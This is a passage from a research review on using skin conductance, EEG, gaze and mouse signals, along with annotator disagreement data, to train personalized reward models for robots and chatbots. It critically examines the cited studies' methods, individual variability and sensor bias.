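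Other researchers use different criteria. Lonsdorf and colleagues searched six months of publications and found 16 that excluded non-responders, with minimum responses ranging from 0.01 to 0.05 microsiemens. Studies that relied on responses to the shock excluded 0–4% of participants, those that relied on both cues excluded 0–10%, and those that used the cues and the shock together excluded 11–14%. The rate of non-responding depends on how strong the stimulus is, how small a response counts and how many misses the researcher allows.

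Lonsdorf and colleagues recommend using the shock, because a person may ignore a cue simply by not having learned what it predicts. That is sensible for deciding whether someone's sweat glands work. But a chatbot's answer is a much milder event than a shock, and probably milder than a picture that warns of one. Someone whose skin responds to every shock might still have a gain near zero for chatbot answers, so the 2.5% and 6% figures are likely to be underestimates for this purpose. (Brain-computer interfaces have a comparable group of users who cannot control them.)

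A person with a flat skin response may still feel afraid. In the first dataset, 32 people had skin responses that were no stronger to the danger cue than to the safe one in the second half of the training, but they reported clearly more fear of the danger cue. A developer who had only their skin conductance data would conclude that they found the two pictures equally frightening.

In the second dataset, 89 of 268 people had larger responses to the safe cue than to the danger cue. This does not establish that a third of people have a reversed gain, because each person saw each cue only nine times, and noise alone can reverse a small difference. To identify the people whose gain really is reversed, researchers would have to test the same people again and see who still responds more to the safe cue.

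Researchers often exclude such participants as "non-learners". Eleven of the publications that Lonsdorf and colleagues reviewed did so, each using a different definition. These exclusions can bias a sample. The 89 people with reversed responses scored higher on average on a questionnaire about general anxiety than the people whose skin responses best distinguished the cues (40.5 against 36.6 points). A strict minimum difference in microsiemens also favors people with large responses. If two people both respond four times as strongly to the danger cue, the study may keep the one with larger responses and exclude the other.

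Published averages tend to describe people whose skin responds well. A developer who takes a calibration rule from this literature will apply it to everyone who wears the sensor, including the kinds of people the researchers excluded.

### From the group to the person

Even among people who do respond, skin conductance is only a rough guide to what they report. In *The ‘Threat of Scream’ paradigm* (Beaurenaut, Tokarski and colleagues, 2020), participants did ten blocks of a task. In five, a recorded scream could come at any moment, and in the other five, they knew they were safe. Skin conductance and the anxiety they reported after each block were both higher under threat.

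The correlation between skin conductance and reported anxiety across each person's own blocks is more relevant to a reward model. It averaged 0.21 among 26 people in the first study and 0.33 among 33 people in a repeat of it. For someone with a correlation of 0.21, skin conductance accounts for only about 4% of the variation in reported anxiety, and a correlation of 0.33 raises that to 11%.

Individuals also varied widely around those averages. If the correlations followed a bell curve, the published effect sizes imply that about 29% of participants in the first study and 17% in the second had a negative correlation, meaning that their skin conductance tended to be lower in the blocks they found more worrying. Each correlation was estimated from only ten blocks, so many of the negative ones are probably due to chance. But with so little data, a developer would also find it hard to tell which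 users' skin conductance really does fall as they become more worried.

A relation across people can also be the reverse of the relation within each person. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) gives the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more experienced, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Advising a typist to speed up in order to make fewer mistakes would be an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of applying a group-level result to an individual.

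A pooled reward model could make the same mistake. Suppose enthusiastic users send many follow-up messages and like most answers, but an extra follow-up from any given user usually means the last answer failed. The model may learn that follow-ups are a good sign, and it would then misinterpret them for nearly every user.

Group results carry over to individuals only when a process is ergodic, which roughly means that it works the same way in everyone and its average and variance stay stable over time. Fisher and colleagues checked how well this holds in six existing datasets of repeated measurements, most of them about mood and one about heart rate and how it changes with breathing. They calculated the same statistics across people at one moment and within one person over time. The averages agreed to some degree, but the results for individuals had two to four times the variance of the results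 for groups. A researcher who saw only the group results would therefore be too confident about what to expect from any one person.

Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, recounts from the same data that fear and avoidance always went together when Fisher and colleagues compared people with one another. Within individuals, however, some people showed no relation between the two, and a few seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a similar case with the stress hormone cortisol. People with mood disorders have higher cortisol levels on average, but a study that followed 30 individuals found that the relation between cortisol and mood differed greatly from person to person. Mattoni, Fisher and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem for brain research in *Group-to-individual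 generalizability and individual-level inferences in cognitive neuroscience*.

None of this shows that the relation between a bodily reaction and its meaning usually reverses from person to person. A rule fitted to pooled data can hold for most people but fail for some, and a group average can't show how many people the rule fails for.

### How a pooled decoder does on a new person

A leave-one-subject-out test estimates how well a pooled model would work for a new user who has provided no calibration data. Researchers train a decoder, a model that infers a mental state from signals, on everyone except one person and then score it on that person. They repeat this until each person has been left out once.

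In *Synheart Capacity*, Debele, Ademtew and Goytom (2026) ran such a test for the company Synheart AI. They used recordings of 21 people doing office work undisturbed, with interruptions, and under time pressure. The decoder classified each one-minute stretch of heartbeat and skin conductance data as high or low in stress and as high or low in effort. Balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on the high and low stretches, so guessing gives 50%.

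Balanced accuracy averaged 71% across the two tasks and all 21 people, but individuals ranged from 45% to 98%. It was above 80% for six people and below 60% for another six. The table shows the best, median and worst results, along with one person for whom the decoder's accuracy was close to chance.

| Participant | Stress | Effort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pp18 (highest) | 98% | 99% | 98% |
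| pp01 (median) | 64% | 79% | 72% |
| pp09 | 51% | 53% | 52% |
| pp20 (lowest) | 55% | 35% | 45% |

Participant pp20 may have a reversed gain, like Cho, the example of a person whose signal falls when an answer is better for her, but one session isn't enough to rule out bad luck. The decoder was right about this person's effort only 35% of the time, so reversing its answers would have made it right 65% of the time. Debele and colleagues attribute this to a poor recording. That isn't a full explanation, since noise normally pulls accuracy toward 50% rather than below it. Bad luck could account for the score because it rests on 81 stretches that overlap heavily, which provide much less independent evidence than 81 separate stretches would.

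Some low scores may also reflect bad labels. The decoder was scored against the condition rather than the feelings people reported, and Debele and colleagues labeled the interruptions in the stress task as high stress. Yet participants reported only slightly more stress when interrupted than when left alone. If pp09 stayed calm through the interruptions, a correct prediction of low stress would have been marked wrong. Relabeling the interruptions as low stress barely changed the average on the stress task (69% instead of 70%), though some individual scores could have risen while others fell, canceling out in the average.

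Other tests of this kind show a narrower spread. Ahmad and Khan (2022), in *A Survey on Physiological Signal Based Emotion Recognition*, trained decoders on heart recordings from two datasets. Accuracy on the person left out of training ranged from 65% to 78% in the dataset with 15 people, and from 49% to 76% in the one with nine.

Ahmad and Khan also cite an earlier comparison in which a decoder tested on new people was only 3% less accurate than one that had already seen data from the people it was tested on. This is compatible with a range from 45% to 98%, because the 3% is a difference between two averages, while the range describes individuals within a single test. If 18 out of 20 people lose nothing and the other two lose 30 percentage points each, the average loss is 3 points.

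A small loss can also hide people whose signals barely change. Neither decoder can read them, so each counts as a loss of zero in the comparison. Debele and colleagues leave individual calibration to future work, so it isn't clear which of their six lowest scorers it would help.

The size of the loss also depends on how researchers divide the data. Many studies shuffle everyone's recordings together and test on a random portion, so the decoder has already trained on other parts of each test person's recordings. Ahmad and Khan consider this unrealistic for practical use, and it probably explains part of the gap between published results. Debele and colleagues note that, on the office recordings, an earlier study that mixed people this way reported up to 75% accuracy, while another that tested only on people left out of training reported a balanced accuracy of 43%. The two studies used different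 signals, so the way they split the data can't be the only reason for the difference.

Testing a decoder on people it was trained on can make it look more accurate than it would be on new people. Bodily signals carry a lot of information about whose they are, so the model can recognize a person and apply what it learned about them. In *MuMTAffect*, Seikavandi, Narcizo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on eye movements, pupil size, facial movements and skin conductance from 69 people. It predicted personality scores well for people it had already seen, but they describe doing so for new people as "an open challenge".

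Training on more people might help. A decoder trained on only 20 people may not have been trained on anyone who responds like pp20, and a larger sample might include enough similar people to calibrate for them as a group. But it wouldn't help with a pair like Cho and Lena, who give the same readings in opposite states.

These two groups reported every person's score, which at least makes such people visible. Ahmad and Khan suggest also using the individual scores to identify and remove outlying participants, so that the rest vary less. Removing the six people who scored below 60% in the office study would raise the average from 71% to 78%, but the decoder would be no more accurate for anyone.

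## Brain, gaze and mouse signals used as rewards

Some researchers have trained simulated robots on people's brain activity, and language models on people's eye and mouse movements. They mostly use the same rule to convert each person's signals into rewards.

### From a brain response to a reward

When a person sees a mistake, including one made by a machine, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential, which researchers record with EEG. It is attractive as feedback because it is involuntary, so the person only has to watch.

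Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used these responses to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to carry a red can to a goal without hitting the objects around it. The brain signals came from a public dataset in which 12 people had watched a real robot that sometimes made errors. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers filter the EEG and cut it into two-second windows around the moments when a person saw what the robot did.
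2. They train a decoder, a small neural network, to separate windows with a robot error from windows without one. The labels record what the robot did, not what the viewer thought of it.
3. Given a new window, the decoder outputs p, the estimated probability that the viewer saw an error.
4. The reward is 1 − p, so a move with p = 0.8 earns 0.2 and a move with p = 0.2 earns 0.8.
5. The researchers add this to the rewards the task itself provides, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the arm's behavior.

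In a leave-one-subject-out test, the pooled decoder was right 70–90% of the time for most people but barely better than chance for some.

Kim and colleagues compared the result with two arms trained without brain signals. The first earned rewards only for delivering the can and lost points for collisions. The second also earned rewards for staying close to an ideal path that the researchers had worked out by hand. In the last third of training, the first arm never succeeded, the second succeeded 54% of the time, and the arm trained with brain signals succeeded 39% of the time.

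Two of the researchers used the same recordings in a second study. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) defined the reward as

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

With this formula, an undecided decoder (p = 0.5) adds nothing. The weight α sets how much the brain signal counts.

| Weight α | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% |
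| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

Success varied a lot within each condition, so the differences between neighboring weights may be due to chance. At the highest weight, the arm had the fewest collisions on average but seldom finished the task, which Kim and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. In the earlier study, the highest weight tried (0.7) gave the best results, so a weight that works well in one setup may not suit another.

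Kim and colleagues then trained separate arms on the signals of each of the 12 people, with α at 0.3. The arms learned faster than with the task reward alone for nearly everyone, including people whose decoders were mediocre. The paper says in one place that each person's decoder was trained on that person's own data, and in another that it was trained on the other eleven people's. If the second description is right, both studies tested pooled decoders, and neither shows what calibrating to the person would add.

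### Why a weak decoder can still help

One reason is that the task has its own reward. Even with a useless brain signal, the arm would gain points for delivering the can and lose points for collisions. A small α keeps a bad decoder from outweighing those points.

Noise also averages out. Suppose a decoder outputs only 0 or 1 and is right 70% of the time for both good and bad moves. Before weighting, a good move gets a reward of +0.5 in 70% of cases and −0.5 in the other 30%, for an average of +0.2. A bad move averages −0.2. A perfect decoder would give +0.5 and −0.5, so the weaker decoder's average rewards are closer to zero but have the right sign. This holds for any accuracy above 50%, as long as errors are equally likely for all kinds of moves.

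The decoder may make more errors on some kinds of movement than on others. Suppose that Ben's brain responds to any sudden movement much as it does to a mistake, although he is happy for the arm to move fast. A third of the arm's moves are fast, and all of the fast ones are good. If the decoder is right about 90% of slow moves and 30% of fast ones, its overall accuracy is still 70%. But fast moves receive an average reward of −0.2, so the arm learns to avoid moves that Ben likes, and training on more of his brain data would only strengthen that avoidance.

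The robot studies could not have detected this kind of systematic misreading. They scored every arm by the same standards, such as whether it delivered the can and how direct its route was. The 12 people never saw the simulated arm, so they could not judge whether it moved as they wanted. The two papers also don't explain how the researchers chose which recording to replay after which move, and they don't report a comparison with shuffled recordings. If the pairing was arbitrary, the brain signal carried no information about the move, and something else must explain the faster learning.

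A chatbot would have less protection from a biased decoder because it has no built-in task reward like the one for the can reaching the goal. If Karl would rather have a blunt answer, the human signal is the only evidence of that.

### People whom an interface can't read

Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which let people control a device through brain activity, have long failed to work for some users. Herbert (2024), in *Analyzing and computing humans by means of the brain using Brain-Computer Interfaces*, cites estimates that 20–40% of users may not reach useful accuracy. Researchers call this "BCI illiteracy" or "BCI inefficiency", which puts less blame on the user.

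Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *EEG dataset and OpenBMI toolbox for three BCI paradigms*, tested 54 healthy people on three interfaces, in two sessions on different days:

- With motor imagery, the person imagines grasping with the left or right hand, and the decoder has to tell which.
- With event-related potentials, the person watches a grid of 36 symbols while groups of them flash. The brain responds differently when the chosen symbol flashes, which lets the person spell.
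- With visual flicker, the person looks at one of four targets that flicker at different rates, and activity in the visual part of the brain follows the rate of that target.

Lee and colleagues set pass marks of 70% accuracy for motor imagery and 90% for the other two. Earlier studies used 60–70% and 80–90%, respectively, so the last column of the table shows how many people would have failed at 60% and 80%.

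| Interface | Failed, session 1 | Failed, session 2 | Failed, session 1, pass mark 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | 30 (55.6%) | 28 (51.9%) | 19 (35.2%) |
| Event-related potentials | 6 (11.1%) | 6 (11.1%) | 1 (1.9%) |
| Visual flicker | 7 (13.0%) | 4 (7.4%) | 2 (3.7%) |

Lowering the pass mark by ten points removes a third of the failures in motor imagery and most of the failures in the other types of interface. The share of people an interface can't read therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the application needs. A lack of personal calibration doesn't explain the motor imagery failures, because each person's decoder was fitted to their own recordings.

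Lee and colleagues report that nobody failed all three interfaces, which is true only when the two sessions are combined. In the first session, participant 23 scored below the pass mark for each, with 63% for motor imagery, 86% for event-related potentials and 53% for flicker. The same participant passed motor imagery on the second day with 78%.

Still, there is a good case for offering several channels. Of the 30 people who failed motor imagery in the first session, 29 passed at least one of the two visual interfaces. Accuracy with motor imagery was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on either visual interface (−0.04 and 0.06), so people who did badly on it were about as likely as anyone else to do well on the others. Accuracies on the two visual interfaces had a correlation of 0.34, which makes them poorer backups for each other. A developer who wants to reach everyone should therefore combine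 channels that fail for different reasons, perhaps a bodily sensor and a simple question.

One test isn't enough to assign a person to a channel. Participant 47 scored 37.5% with flicker in the first session and 93.5% in the second, while participant 23 scored low in both. Temporary states may explain some of this variation, but the evidence is mixed. In Herbert's review, one study of 33 students found that the more motivated ones communicated faster. Another, of 52 people, found no relation between accuracy and how people said they felt. It did find that people's predictions of their own accuracy were related to their results, so asking users whether a channel works for them may help.

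Users of these interfaces can also see errors, because the wrong letter appears on the screen. Someone whose brain responses serve as rewards gets no such warning, so the developer could detect the failure only with anchors for that person.

### Equipment that reads some bodies worse

A sensor can also fail before the signal reaches a decoder. EEG electrodes need contact with the scalp, usually through a conductive gel, and thick or curly hair interferes with that contact. In *Hair me out*, Louis, Webster and colleagues (2022) explain that adding more gel can connect neighboring electrodes and blur the location of the signal. EEG researchers therefore commonly exclude people with such hair. Hairstyles such as braids and cornrows are another obstacle because they can be slow and expensive to redo. Louis and colleagues also reviewed the manuals of popular EEG devices and found no instructions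 for thick, curly hair and only pictures of people with straight hair.

Poor contact mainly adds noise. If the decoder outputs probabilities near 0.5 for noisy recordings, the formula 0.5 − p gives rewards near zero, and people with poor contact will have less influence on a system that pools many people's rewards. Excluding these people instead leaves the decoder with no training data from them.

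Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures brain activity by shining light through the scalp and detecting changes in blood oxygen. Melanin, the pigment in skin and hair, absorbs some of that light. *Melanin Bias in Cerebral fNIRS* notes that the light crosses the skin twice, on its way to the brain and on its way back to the detector. *Modality-level obstacles and initiatives to improve representation* reports that this absorption systematically weakens the signal and probably makes changes in oxygen look smaller than they are. In the measurement model, darker skin lowers the gain, which averaging more readings can't correct.

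Hair adds to the loss because dark hair absorbs more light, and thick or coarse hair can block or scatter it. *Quantifying the Impact of Hair and Skin Characteristics on Signal Quality* found these effects particularly at the side and back of the head, so signal quality may differ less between people when the sensors are on the forehead. Kelly, Bortfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the reliability of functional near-infrared spectroscopy data*, also found lower signal quality in people with darker skin and hair. Their sample was 73 young adults, after they excluded seven others for poor recordings.

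For EEG, at least, better equipment and preparation seem to solve much of the problem. *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups* (Fakorede, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 White adults with 17 adults from underrepresented groups, nine of them Black and six Asian. The researchers used only eight electrodes, mostly along the midline of the head. These were dry electrodes with flexible prongs that part the hair. Before the visit, staff discussed hairstyles with participants so that braids would leave the midline exposed. Participants then responded to sounds while sitting and while standing.

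The two groups lost similar amounts of data (8.3% and 9.9%). Fakorede and colleagues compared how precisely they could measure the size and timing of a brain response, and found the groups statistically equivalent in 16 of 18 comparisons. When they restricted the second group to the nine people with textured hair, 15 of 18 were equivalent. The exceptions all involved sounds that each person heard only five times per posture, so they may reflect too little data.

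Some of these results met only a lenient standard for equivalence. For the size of the response, Fakorede and colleagues treated any difference in measurement error below 1.64 microvolts as negligible, but most of the average errors they compared were smaller than that, so one group could have had twice the other's error and the two would still have counted as equivalent. Most of the observed differences were much smaller than the limit, which is more reassuring than the test result. Equal precision doesn't guarantee that a decoder will work equally well for both groups, especially if it was trained on older data.

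### What the mouse and the eyes add

Most computer users have a mouse, and many have a webcam that can roughly track their gaze. Chang and colleagues built the IFLLM dataset to find out how much gaze and mouse signals reveal about preferences. It contains 1,336 tasks done by 59 paid online workers. In each task, a worker chose a topic and asked at least three questions about it, while software logged gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. In 695 tasks, the worker saw answers from two language models side by side and picked the better one. In the other 641, the worker saw one answer at a time.

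Reward models that used only the text predicted the side-by-side choices with about 55% accuracy, little better than guessing. Chang and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many small decision trees, on features of the workers' behavior and the lengths of the texts. It reached 64% accuracy with both mouse and gaze data, 63% without gaze data, and 61% without mouse data. People tended to spend longer on the answers they liked and to read further into them. On longer answers, the mouse followed the eyes closely because people had to scroll.

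The 64% accuracy is probably too high. Chang and colleagues kept the 50 most useful features, but chose them using the whole dataset, including the choices they later used for testing. With all the features, accuracy was 61%. They also split the data by comparison rather than by person, so the forest was probably tested mostly on workers it had trained on, and its accuracy on a new user could be lower.

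The workers read in very different ways. Some read an answer through, quickly or slowly, and paused at the end. Others read up to a point and then went back, and some hardly read the answer at all. Treating more reading time as a sign of a better answer would give wrong results for a person who lingers over answers that confuse them.

Chang and colleagues tried adding user identity as an input, but the forest either didn't use it or did worse, so they dropped it. This is weak evidence that individual differences don't matter, because they gave separate codes only to the five most active workers, and the forest couldn't fit a separate rule to any of the other 54.

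The test was hard even for those five. To learn that one worker lingers over bad answers, a tree has to separate out that worker and then find a different pattern in that worker's choices alone, and there were few choices to learn from. The 27 busiest workers did 80% of the tasks, about 40 each on average, and only around half of those were side-by-side comparisons.

The side-by-side layout also removes some of the differences that a worker's identity could have explained. Several features compare the time spent on the left and right answers. A slow reader is slow on both, so the reader's baseline largely cancels out. This doesn't happen when workers rate one answer at a time, and the forest explained only about 5% of the variation in those ratings. Chang and colleagues suggest that workers lean toward higher or lower scores and seldom vary them within a session. If so, knowing the worker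 might have helped most with these ratings.

Chang and colleagues report how closely the mouse follows the gaze for each worker, but not how well the forest predicts each worker's choices. A leave-one-subject-out test could measure the forest's accuracy for each worker. Consistent accuracy across all 59 workers would be much better evidence for a shared rule than a null result for five of them.

Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had another language model grade their answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text raised the average grade by 0.12 points. Predictions that used the mouse without gaze raised it by 0.35, but adding gaze cut the gain to 0.19, even though it made the predictions slightly more accurate. The grades measure general quality, not whether the trained models suited the workers whose behavior had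 influenced their training.

Another limit is that the forest can score only answers that someone has read in front of a sensor, so each new round of training would need people to read more answers. A text-based reward model can score any new answer without a reader.

### Recording annotators' brains

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes recording annotators' brain activity while they judge a chatbot's answers. The chatbot would then learn to maximize the average of

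r(x, y) + α × B(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

r is the score that an ordinary reward model gives answer y to prompt x. B is a number derived from brain activity related to how much the annotator values the answer. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and starting models give the answer. α and β are the weights on the brain signal and the penalty.

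Donoso estimates that adding EEG to an annotation session would raise its cost only slightly. Functional MRI, which also measures activity deep in the brain, would provide more detail, but it costs more and requires annotators to lie still in a scanner. Since nobody could read every answer the chatbot produces during training, a second model could learn to predict B for new answers. Brain signals might also show how confident an annotator is. If Ruth picked the sympathetic answer but was nearly undecided, the developers could give her choice less weight.

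The proposal is theoretical. Donoso cites a 2026 experiment that used EEG to align image generation with people's preferences, but doesn't test the method on a chatbot.

Donoso argues that some of the brain's valuation processes are automatic and therefore more objective than ratings. An automatic response is probably harder to fake, but it can still differ in size or direction between people. Donoso acknowledges that brain data are highly individual and assumes that developers will normalize the signal appropriately. That assumption matters a great deal, because ordinary scaling can't correct a reversed or flat signal. B also doesn't take the person as an input, so, like any pooled score, it would be the same for Karl as for everyone else.

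The plan has one advantage over reading brain signals alone, which is that each recording comes with an explicit choice that developers could use to check the annotator for a reversed gain. But the check helps least when B and the choice disagree, which is also when brain data would add the most. In that case, Ruth's brain may have registered something her choice left out, or the decoder may have misread her.

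## When annotators disagree: mistakes, unclear tasks or different values

Annotators often disagree about which of two answers is better, and developers commonly settle this by majority vote. If two annotators prefer a sympathetic answer and a third prefers a blunt one, the training data records only that the sympathetic answer won, as it would after a unanimous vote. Whether the lost information matters depends on why the third annotator disagreed.

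### Three sources of disagreement

An annotator can make a mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot conversations that users rated from 0 to 100. A chatbot repeated the user's prompt word for word, and the same person rated this answer 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, which suggests they read it carelessly when they gave it 47.

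The task can also be unclear. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer describes the server in the first person, while the other prints a database prompt and waits for a command. Two annotators may disagree only because they guess differently at what the user wanted.

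Finally, annotators can disagree because they want different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. More careful annotation or clearer instructions would not make them agree.

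Some cases aren't clearly mistakes, unclear tasks or different values. One PRISM user rated the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and then 54. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the user may have noticed a different quality each time. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms on the spot.

An unclear task can also hide a stable difference in what people want. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from unclear guidelines as noise to fix, and disagreement from personal beliefs as signal to keep. But users will still write vague prompts, even if those prompts are clarified for annotators. If most people want reassurance when they make a vague request, but Karl always wants practical steps, a reward model given only the text will still mispredict his preference.

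### Data that would tell them apart

| Source | The same person judges the item again | Someone clarifies the prompt | The same person judges other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The judgment often changes | The disagreement mostly remains | No consistent pattern |
| Unclear task | The judgment may or may not change | The disagreement shrinks | A pattern only if the person habitually reads prompts one way |
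| Stable difference | The judgment stays the same | The disagreement remains | The person leans the same way |

Weak preferences are unstable when people judge the same answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. Where they had first called one answer "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were fairly steady, giving the same rating on a five-point scale in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats. But they were rating how similar two answers were, which is less personal than judging which is better.

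In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). In 44 of those 136, the exchanges were exactly the same, and the researchers judged that the ratings in 25 of the 44 reflected no real opinion. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. We can't estimate how much feedback is meaningless from these 25 cases, because the researchers selected the 44 for their inconsistent ratings. They also used the content of the exchanges to decide which ratings reflected no opinion, so a greeting was almost certain to be counted.

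Repeating items does not identify annotators who misunderstand a task in the same way every time. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may give stable ratings. Researchers would have to clarify the instructions or ask the annotators how they understood them.

When an annotator differs from others consistently across items, the difference may still be in how high they rate in general rather than in what they prefer. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the output of eight AI systems on 290 items, and their average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. But they also disagreed about which systems were better, so much that their ratings did not establish an overall winner.

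*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for separating mistakes from valid differences. Annotators labeled whether one sentence follows from another, explained each label, and later judged whether each label and explanation made sense. If an annotator rejects their own earlier label, that label was probably a mistake.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data (500 items and four annotators) to model what affects whether a judge accepts a label. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between particular pairings of labeler and judge, and 0.02 between labelers. They conclude that the disagreement depends mostly on the people involved. However, the largest variance reflects how strict each judge is, which is again a baseline. The variance between pairings is closest to a real difference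 in interpretation, but it is much smaller, and Chew and colleagues caution that even this might come from two people sharing a shortcut. Four judges are also very few for estimating how much people in general differ.

### The argument against majority votes

The case for keeping every annotator's judgment rests on four premises:

1. For some tasks, the right answer depends on the person. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, argue that subjective tasks neither have nor need a single correct label. Their example is judging who is to blame in a personal conflict.
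2. On these tasks, some of the disagreement is systematic, so knowing more about an annotator makes it easier to predict how they will judge.
3. A majority vote erases that information. If the same people keep losing the vote, a model trained on the winning labels learns nothing about what they think.
4. The lost judgments matter, either because the model will serve people who share them or because the outvoted people are the ones the decision affects.

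If all four premises hold, developers should record who made each judgment and train on all the judgments. The first premise fails for arithmetic, so the argument applies only to some tasks.

Plepi and colleagues' results give the second premise limited support. Their dataset contained 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models that had information about each user predicted individual verdicts with up to 86% accuracy. But on conflicts that hadn't appeared in training, the best accuracy was 70%, and always guessing the more common verdict would be right for about 71% of the whole dataset. Much of the models' success therefore seems to come from training on other users' verdicts about the same conflict.

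*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) was an early attempt to act on the fourth premise. When a statement insults a small group, most of the people who label it usually don't belong to that group. Fleisig and colleagues built one model to predict which group a statement targets, and another to predict how offensive a particular annotator would find it on a scale from 0 to 4. The second model received the text, the annotator's demographic details, and their answers to a survey about their experiences online. Together, the two models could estimate how offensive annotators from the targeted group would find the statement.

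Using the text alone, the system's predictions of an individual's rating were off by an average of 0.88 points. Adding the demographic details and survey answers reduced this error to 0.69, and reduced the error in predicting the average rating by members of the targeted group from 0.76 to 0.59. The system was weakest at identifying the target, naming exactly the right groups in only 58% of 100 hand-labeled examples.

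This is better evidence that judgments vary between individuals than that they vary between groups. More than 91% of the distinct profiles matched only one annotator each, so the model may have partly learned to recognize individuals. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using such predictions to decide when to consult members of a group, not to replace consulting them.

### How much of it is carelessness?

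An opponent can accept that people have different values but doubt that annotation data contain much evidence of them, because most dissenting labels could be mistakes. Keeping all of those labels would then mostly preserve mistakes.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that individual annotators were sometimes inconsistent in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

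Annotators' reading behavior also suggests that some disagreement comes from indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that going back and forth between two answers was more common among annotators who disagreed with each other, while re-reading was more common among those who agreed.

The usual reply is that careful annotators are inconsistent too. Ghafouri and colleagues say inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and they found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict it. This is only a partial defense, because attentive people may still have no settled opinion.

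When annotators are careless, it is better to clean the data than to take a vote. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove unreliable labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. On synthetic data with such disagreements, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining annotations. How well it works on real data depends on whether the disagreements follow the recorded backgrounds.

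A vote won't necessarily cancel the errors either, because inconsistent annotators can differ systematically from the rest. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. But filtering them out could remove a viewpoint. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favor strict annotators over those who make finer distinctions.

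The objection therefore shows that not every dissenting label is informative, but some still may be. Repeated judgments would help to estimate how many are, though few preference datasets include them.

### Reward models are decisive even when people are split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten categories by cause.

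| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

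The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotation errors, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim. They inferred the causes by reading the answers, and two answers can differ in length without the difference causing the disagreement. None of the ten categories is for annotators' mistakes, although missing an error in an answer comes close. They also didn't check whether an annotator who chose a short answer once tended to do so again.

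Their finding about reward models doesn't depend on these causes. They combined the annotators' labels in HelpSteer2 and trained one model to predict the resulting helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. When annotators agreed on the better answer, the model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the average difference was still 1.34. For pairs that most annotators called a tie, it was 0.86.

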